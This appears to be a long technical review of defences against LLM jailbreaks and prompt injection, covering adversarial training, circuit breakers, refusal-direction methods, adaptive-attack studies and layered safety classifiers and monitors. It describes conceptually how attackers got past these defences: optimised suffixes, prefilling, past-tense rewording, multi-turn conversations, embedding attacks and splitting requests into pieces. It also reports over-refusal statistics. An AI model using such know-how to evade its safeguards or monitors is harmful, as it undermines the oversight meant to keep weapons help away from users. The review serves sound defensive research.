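The theorem on safety and usefulness makes three assumptions. Around a harmful request, the model's perception of harm must respond only to a definite set of directions, at least for very small changes. The functions involved must be analytic (smooth enough that their values on any small region determine them everywhere) on a connected region that contains both harmful and harmless prompts. The function that cancels R exactly on harmful prompts must also differ from the one that gives the desired behaviour exactly on harmless prompts. No setting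 of the weights can then meet both requirements, because an analytic function's values on harmful prompts determine its values on harmless ones.

This is a valid proof of a conditional statement, but it relies most heavily on the last assumption. Chen and colleagues think that this assumption will usually hold, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it for every concrete model. The proof also shows only that a model can't meet both demands exactly. No analytic function can equal 0 everywhere between 0 and 1 and equal 1 everywhere between 2 and 3, but the function 1/(1 + e^(−40(x − 1.5))) comes within about two billionths of doing so. A model might similarly come close enough to both demands for any practical purpose, and Chen and colleagues agree that partial suppression may be sufficient. The theory also allows continuous changes to the prompt, whereas an attacker who types text must choose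 whole tokens, and there may be no usable text along a given escape direction.

Chen and colleagues tested five attacks on five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. They moved gradually from each refused prompt to its successful jailbreak and found that escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. However, they used a single direction taken from the original prompt as a stand-in for the directions that affect perceived harm. Almost any other change then counts as leaving perceived harm untouched, so a high share for escape directions is less surprising. They propose a stronger test that would compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones and with harmless rewordings.

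Those experiments did not measure the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The empirical evidence for it comes from training studies, such as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's retraining of GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests. Better data might reduce the over-refusal they found, and the theorem does not rule this out.

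## Can a model be trained to withstand attacks?

A model's training seems to matter more than its size for resisting jailbreaks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods on 33 models in *HarmBench*. They found no link between size and resistance within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families from different developers. Researchers have since tried several ways to train models to resist attacks. Most of them sharply reduced the success of published attacks, but the ones that determined attackers later tested did much worse against them.

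### Training against attacks on the text

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it, so that it learns to resist them. Training a model to refuse a fixed set of known jailbreaks becomes less useful as the model changes, so Mazeika's team instead ran the GCG suffix search during training, always against the latest version of the model. They called the method R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense.

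GCG took about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model, which was too slow to repeat for every training example. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes attached and improves the suffixes a little at a time. At each training step it draws eight requests from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on each one's suffix, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps it restarts a fifth of the suffixes to keep them varied. The full run of 500 steps took 128 chip-hours (16 hours on eight chips). Searching from scratch for each of the 4,000 examples would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

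The model learns by minimising

L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x) + L_chat,

where x is a request with its suffix and t is the compliant opening that the suffix should produce. If the model still gives t a probability of 0.9, the first term is 2.3, and at a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01. The second term pushes the model towards a fixed refusal. L_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

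GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The training mostly taught the model to resist gibberish suffixes. It also improved resistance to every other attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks that look nothing like GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded on 88.7% of requests to an ordinary Mistral chat model and 7.8% of requests to the R2D2 model, while PAIR's success rate fell only from 69.5% to 59.9%. Rewording requests in the past tense also defeated R2D2 almost every time.

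Adversarial training probably also made R2D2 somewhat less useful, though the size of the loss is unclear. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model, but Zou and colleagues measured 7.60 for the same model. R2D2 and Mistral's model also learned from different conversations, so adversarial training may account for only part of the difference in scores.

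### Training against altered activations

Searching for attack text is slow because tokens are discrete. Activations are continuous, so a program can follow the gradient to change them directly, which is faster. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* to do adversarial training with much less compute.

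Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer and a refusal. Write f(x) for the model's activations partway through its layers, and g for the rest of the model, which turns those activations into an answer. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find a change δ, no larger than a set limit ε, that minimises loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer).

2. Adjust the weights to minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

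The change δ stands in for whatever a jailbreak might do to the model's internal state, so nobody has to find text that would produce it. Sheshadri's team applied changes at four layers at once, and only to the request's tokens. They combined this with refusal training and an earlier method that alters the numerical representation of the input. On Llama 3 8B, the combination gave the following attack success rates.

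| Attack | Original model | More refusal training only | With both kinds of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Extra refusal training accounts for much of the gain, except against PAIR. The rates are probably all too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues read responses and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were errors by the judge model. The model in the final column scored 61.3% on a test of general knowledge, down from 63.8%, and still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

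On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure while running the model about 1/700 as many times during training. It also caused less over-refusal than R2D2. The original Llama 2 complied with 97.6% of harmless requests, the latent-trained version with 96.2% and the R2D2 version with 93.8%.

However, these tests used only existing attacks, which no one had redesigned for this defence. Sheshadri's team found their Llama 3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they succeeded. One possible reason is that the training always aims δ at a harmful answer chosen beforehand, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answers. Leaving out the target is not enough by itself. When the program only pushed the model away from refusing, the defence was about as good as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others. *Target-free Latent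 Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the method's remaining weakness to the narrow range of harmful answers covered in training. It proposes using plain harmful requests, without target answers, to draw varied harmful responses from the model, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

### Circuit breakers

Both kinds of adversarial training still teach the model to refuse. A team led by Zou, the first author of the GCG paper, instead tried to make the model unable to finish a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. They reasoned that there are countless ways to ask for something harmful, but that the model's internal states while it writes the harmful answer should be similar. Their method, circuit breaking, changes those states.

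Training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, because a request might trigger a refusal before any harmful state appears. The other contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, refusals. Let h_old be the original model's activation at some point in a text and h_new the activation of the model in training. The two losses are

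L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)), on the harmful answers,

L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖, on the text to preserve.

The cosine measures how closely two activations point the same way. It equals 1 when training starts, because the two models are identical, and 0 when the activations are at right angles. Minimising L_reroute therefore turns the new activation until it is at right angles to the one that used to produce harmful text. Turning it further doesn't reduce the loss, because L_reroute takes the maximum of the cosine and 0. L_retain is the distance between the two activations, and minimising it keeps the model's other activations close to the originals.

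The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain.

Training starts with all the weight on the loss that diverts the harmful states, then steadily shifts weight to the other loss until the two count equally. After training, a model that begins a harmful answer tends to drift into a refusal or incoherent text.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of attack that they had not used in training. These are some of the success rates.

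| Attack | Mistral (7B) | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

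The prefilling result is the most impressive, given how shallow ordinary refusal training is. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. Over-refusal on a sample of ordinary user requests rose more noticeably, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The protection also depended on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to other categories depended on how closely they resembled its own. This suggests that the harmful states are less alike than the original reasoning assumed.

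Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first challenge within weeks, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and an attacker with the weights can set these numbers freely, even to values that match no real token. Schwinn and Geisler doubted that any model could resist such an attacker. They replaced the optimiser in Zou's embedding attack and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they sampled 20 responses during each attack, every request succeeded on both models.

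Some of that last step came from counting the best of 20 responses. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the defence failed to stop this kind of attacker, but the result doesn't show that it made anything worse. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistic against closed models, whose users can send only text. They treat it as a sanity check on claims of unusual robustness.

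People using only text also succeeded. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers hold multi-turn conversations with models protected by circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and similar methods. The red-teamers' success rate exceeded 70% on HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks had reported single-digit success rates against these defences. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so this doesn't contradict their measurements. But anyone using a chat model can send a second message, so a defence for single-turn conversations covers only part of normal use.

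### Reasoning about the policy

In most refusal training, a model sees examples of good and bad answers and has to infer the rules from them. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI instead taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. A model with the relevant policy in its prompt writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model keeps the good examples, and OpenAI trains on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn both the rules and the habit of consulting them. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward from a judge model that can see the policy.

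Guan's team reported that this both improved resistance to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal. That is plausible, since a model that can work out the purpose of a request can rely less on alarming words. But reasoning can also lead to the wrong conclusion, as when OpenAI's o1 models answered past-tense requests because they seemed historical.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to attacks. They attacked the models in several ways and varied how much computation the models used for each answer. In many settings the attack success rate fell towards zero as computation increased, although the researchers had not trained the models against the attacks. An important exception was misuse requests where the policy was open to interpretation,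 since longer reasoning doesn't settle a question that the rules leave open. Later studies have found that attackers can exploit long reasoning to make a model less likely to refuse.

A developer who relies on longer reasoning for protection also pays for extra computation on every answer, including answers to the great majority of users who are not attacking the model, whereas adversarial training is a large one-time expense.

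### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

For GPT-5, OpenAI turned to safe-completion training, in which an answer's reward is its helpfulness, h, multiplied by its safety, s. In an example with invented values, a chemistry question could come from a student or from someone planning harm. A fully detailed answer might get h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle but omits the operational detail might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the training encourages this kind of answer over the other two.

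The reward depends on what the answer contains, so the model doesn't have to judge correctly who is asking. This matters because many jailbreaks misrepresent the user's purpose. If the model would give the student and the attacker the same limited answer, the attacker gains less by deceiving it. The reward also reduces the incentive to over-refuse, because the model can give some help with a borderline request at little risk.

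Yuan and colleagues found that, on ChatGPT prompts, this training made answers to dual-use requests safer, answers in general more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. Because the test used requests people normally send, it can't establish how the model fares against someone who revises a prompt until it works. An attacker might, for instance, ask separately for pieces of information that are each acceptable alone.

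### Backup mechanisms for refusal

A more recent proposal starts from the finding that erasing one direction in a model's activations can stop it from refusing. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) apply the safety-engineering principle that a system should default to the safe state when part of it fails. Current models default to the unsafe state instead. Coalson and Hong found that six different jailbreaks all weakened the same refusal direction, by up to 83%, and that the models then complied.

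Their method forces a model to learn several independent ways to refuse. It first finds a direction whose removal disables refusal. It then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while that direction is missing, which the model can do only by developing another. The next round finds the new direction, removes both, and trains again. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, each activation h becomes

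h′ = h − QQᵀh,

which deletes everything that lies along any of them. This happens only on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, a second loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

Across five models, the method reduced attack success by 90.3 to 97.3%, to an average of 1.6%. The models complied with an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts, the highest rate among the robust methods compared. A rival defence cut GCG's success on a Llama 2 model from 58.0% to 3.5%, but the model then answered only 30.0% of the harmless, dangerous-sounding prompts from a test called XSTest, down from 72.0%. Coalson and Hong's figures may somewhat understate their method's over-refusal, because their training data included 200 other XSTest prompts.

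The six attacks behind the main result include GCG, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks, all of which predate the method. An attacker who knew how the method worked would look for a prompt that weakens all the refusal directions together. The method's success against attacks that happen to weaken one direction is encouraging, but does not show that this harder search would fail.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

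In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew about them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr's team bypassed most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Of the 12 defences, only circuit breakers and RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, were designed to stop jailbreaks. The other ten defend against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore injected instructions. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that scan for them. Data Sentinel and MELON detect injections using something the attacker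 doesn't know, such as a secret phrase that the model should repeat if nobody has tampered with the input.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence:

- A gradient search, which was GCG as originally published. They used it only on RPO.
- A language model without safety training that learned by reinforcement. It read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It had 32 such sessions per request, and training adjusted its weights between them.
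- An evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the best attacks so far and another model scored the results, for up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers, while GCG reached 96% against RPO. StruQ failed in every case, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker redirected the protected model about as well as an undefended one. Nasr's team checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled.

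They tested the remaining defences, along with Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads material that an attacker has altered. The static attack in the table is AgentDojo's fixed template.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
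| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded on three-quarters of the same tasks when the model had no defence. A score of zero on a fixed test is therefore very weak evidence that a model can resist attacks. PIGuard was the strongest filter, but Gemini finished barely half as many ordinary tasks with it in place.

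On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. People had an advantage because hundreds of them could try each task, while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

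Nasr and colleagues argue from earlier work on image classifiers that training against a fixed or weak set of attacks doesn't generalise. Only training that optimises the attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, they say, and only against the kinds of attack it used. This fits R2D2's record. It fits circuit breakers less well, although Nasr's team class them with defences that train on attacks. Circuit breakers train on harmful answers and were meant to work whatever the attack, so their failure needs another explanation. The uneven results across categories of harm suggest that the training never covered all the internal states that can lead to a harmful answer.

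The study provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its size suggests, because only two of its 12 defences address them. In both of those tests, each request was attempted 160 times, in 32 sessions of five rounds. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. Circuit breakers could therefore stop nearly every attempt and still show a 100% attack success rate, because one success per request is enough.

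### Is an unlimited attacker the right test?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has plentiful computing power and knows how the defence works. They say they want to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. This is normal in computer security, where a defence counts as broken even if breaking it takes a day's work on rented hardware.

A company selling access to a chat model could reply that it doesn't face such attackers. Its users see only replies, pay for their queries and may lose their accounts after a few dozen suspicious ones. If training raises the work needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to two days, most people will give up, and a success rate of 100% doesn't show that benefit. Some of Nasr's data support this view. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but only 0.4% did with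 MELON in place. MELON failed by the study's main standard, yet it seems to have made each attempt on that model far less likely to work. The evidence is thin, because each defence faced a single task and the participants varied in skill. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%.

The reply is weaker than it looks, though, because the attackers in the study rarely needed their large budgets. When the evolutionary search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Someone could send that many messages by hand in an afternoon. The search did have help that an ordinary user lacks, including the filters' confidence scores. But once one person finds a technique that works on most requests, others can copy it until the developer responds.

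Both positions are right, but about different claims. A developer who calls a defence robust should test it against the best attackers, since the claim is about them. A developer deciding whether to add a defence to a product needs to know how much extra work it causes attackers, which means running the same attack with and without it and counting the attempts. Nasr's team did this for the AgentDojo defences but reported no such comparison for circuit breakers.

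The reply fails completely for open-weight models, because attackers can make unlimited attempts in private, read every activation, and fine-tune the model to undo its training. R2D2, latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and fail-closed alignment were all demonstrated on open-weight models, so the strict standard is the fair one for them as long as users hold the weights. Deliberative alignment and safe completions, neither of which was among the 12 defences, protect models that OpenAI runs on its own computers, where limits on attempts are realistic.

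## What do classifiers and other filters around the model add?

A company that runs a chat model on its own computers can also check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now do this for requests that could help someone make a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, while still training their models to refuse them. Their main additional tool is the safeguard classifier, which flags or blocks harmful text. It can be a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's activations.

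### Why refusals were not enough

For most harmful requests, an occasional failure does limited damage. Developers worry more about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model with expert knowledge might give a novice abilities they could not otherwise get. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built against this danger. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because a novice would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step of a long process and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

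They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The true protection would be weaker, because real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can retry the ones that failed. But a filter can still hinder a long project without stopping every answer.

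Refusal training added little in Sharma's comparison. The researchers tested several set-ups on a random sample of the prompts people had sent while trying to break an early version of the filters.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

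The rates start low because many participants reworded the questions so heavily that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail. The sample consists of attempts to get past refusals, so the rates don't measure how often refusal training stops a plain request.

Filters also let companies release models they would otherwise hold back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar condition when the company introduced its classifiers.

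### How a request passes through the layers

In a typical layered system, an input classifier examines the user's message and can block it before the model answers. If the message passes, the model may still refuse. If it answers, an output classifier checks the text as the model produces it and can stop the answer partway through. The company can later review an account's activity across many conversations and restrict or close the account.

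Checking the output is useful because many jailbreaks change only the prompt. A GCG suffix or a many-shot prompt can make a request look different, but the answer must still contain the harmful information in some form. A classifier that receives only the answer isn't exposed to the suffix. It also has only one task, so it lacks the competing objectives that Wei's attacks exploited.

If a jailbreak gets past the model on 10% of attempts and past a filter on 5%, it gets past both on 0.5% only if the two fail independently. A disguised request that confuses the model may well confuse the filter too. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its current flagship model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

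### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma's team had a model without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a language model invent further attacks. They then added harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tuned two language models on all of this data, one to judge inputs and the other to judge outputs.

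Because the rules are in ordinary language, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing them and generating new training data. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because it helps the classifiers learn to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry.

The output classifier has to work while the user is reading. After each token t it estimates p_t, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if p_t passes a threshold. Training minimises

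L = λ × L_text − Σ_t [y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)],

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier close to a normal language model, and λ sets its weight. During training, Sharma's team gradually replaced p_t with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, since one high estimate ends the answer and a lower one afterwards can't restart it.

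An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers was too cautious to deploy because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds, varied the training data more and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It then tested this version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts aimed at chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place.

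The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the earlier comparison because the team had discarded every prompt that failed on a model without refusal training. Some of the remaining attacks used disguises absent from the classifiers' training data, and some were designed to get past classifiers. That makes the test harder than most fixed tests. But nobody revised the prompts in response to the filter's decisions, so the attacks were still static.

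Sharma and colleagues also tested three ways of instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these, refused fewer ordinary conversations and used less computation. Larger classifiers and more training data improved the results further.

### What a small error rate means at scale

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Every user shares the cost of the extra computation, including people who never ask about chemistry.

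The refusals are less visible in an average, but at this rate a million harmless exchanges would produce

1,000,000 × 0.0038 = 3,800 wrongly blocked exchanges.

The estimate is rough. An increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic found that it was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues also saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than the average suggests.

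False alarms also greatly outnumber real attacks if real attacks are rare. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter catches 95% of them. It would block about ten harmful exchanges and 3,800 harmless ones, so only about one block in 400 would be correct. A single block would be very weak evidence that a user meant harm.

### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system use less computation and be harder to evade. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past separate input and output classifiers by scattering a request through harmless-looking material, or by getting the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer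 together with the conversation that led to it. Human testers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair, because a larger model now had to process every answer. The team reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which makes the final decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each alarm only triggers a second check.

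In the first version of the cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If reading everything with the expensive classifier costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The lightweight first-stage classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, so further savings had to come from there. Newer, more efficient models had also helped. Altogether, this version used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

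### Reading the model's own activations

Cunningham's team then replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe covering every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

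The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a problem for a probe that must judge an answer as it unfolds. Two conversations may share a harmless opening, with only one turning harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens at a time to give a smoothed score z_t, and weighted the training loss at each position by

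w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where the sum runs over every position s, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would carry 99.8% of the weight. The harmless opening therefore hardly affects training on a harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

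The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract weapons information and whose conversations were excluded from the training data. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to miss different attacks. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

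In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange too, and the decision depends on

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe's success fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's activations can register harm even when the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* goes further and argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. The test on collected attacks supports only the narrower claim that the probe and the external classifier complement each other.

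Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further screening, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

| System | Computation (rebuilt first generation = 100) | Traffic refused | Refusals per million exchanges |
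|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as published in 2025 | not compared | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| First generation, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

If all the refused exchanges were harmless, the final system would wrongly block 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 in 2025. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but the figures measure slightly different things: the older one is the increase over the model's own refusals, while the newer one is the share of traffic that the filter flags. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation system, which is a fairer baseline, the drop is about a third. Much of the improvement in refusals therefore seems to come from better-tuned classifiers and thresholds rather than from the new design. The saving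 in computation is much larger and appears in both comparisons.

Even at the new rate, only about one block in 50 would be correct, assuming the same invented figure of ten attempts per million.

### OpenAI's monitors for biology and cyberattacks

OpenAI uses a similar layered design. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its earlier systems began with a filter that used little compute to identify sensitive topics, followed by a classifier that used more compute to check the flagged conversations. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for attempts to misuse the model. A topic filter can flag a conversation whatever purpose an attacker states, but it will presumably send more ordinary biology questions for a second check.

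For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI uses the same monitor design for biological and chemical risks as for cybersecurity. The monitor checks relevant prompts and answers, sends higher-risk cyber content for deeper review, and blocks answers that break the company's policy. Since GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI has also used activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations. If these suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs. A false alarm at this stage may therefore only briefly delay a legitimate user's answer.

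OpenAI has also strengthened the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives separate scores for biology, measured without the monitors.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 91.1% | 97.0% |
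| Harmless: not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In the last row, over-refusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% of the harmless test requests. These are OpenAI's own tests and don't represent average traffic, but they suggest that improving refusals still means refusing more legitimate biology users.

Astra also has a monitor for a different danger: the model itself taking actions the user didn't authorise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitoring requires significant computing power. It can also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

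### Repairing a filter after a new attack

Developers can retrain a filter without changing the model it protects. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples of a new attack. They used six published attack methods, including PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier screening the prompts.

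Given one successful example of each attack method, a language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on these imitations and on harmless conversations. Afterwards, new attacks using the same methods succeeded over 240 times less often. Modified versions of each method, such as the same attack with an added encoding, succeeded over 15 times less often. A simpler approach, having a language model write text-matching rules, also worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the modified ones.

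The number of imitations mattered a great deal. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate steady. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also have benefited from training on the same kind of conversations they used to measure refusals.

The method relies on the developer noticing successful jailbreaks. An attacker who needs just one answer may get it before the developer notices, and undetected attacks never reach the training data. The method works best against people who need many answers over a long period, as most plans for a complex weapon would require.

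Anthropic has since made a similar repair on a deployed model. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of its cyber safeguards, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A test like Peng's, which measured refusals on general conversation, could easily miss this increase, because the harmless requests most likely to be flagged are those that resemble the attack.

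### The safety margin around Fable 5

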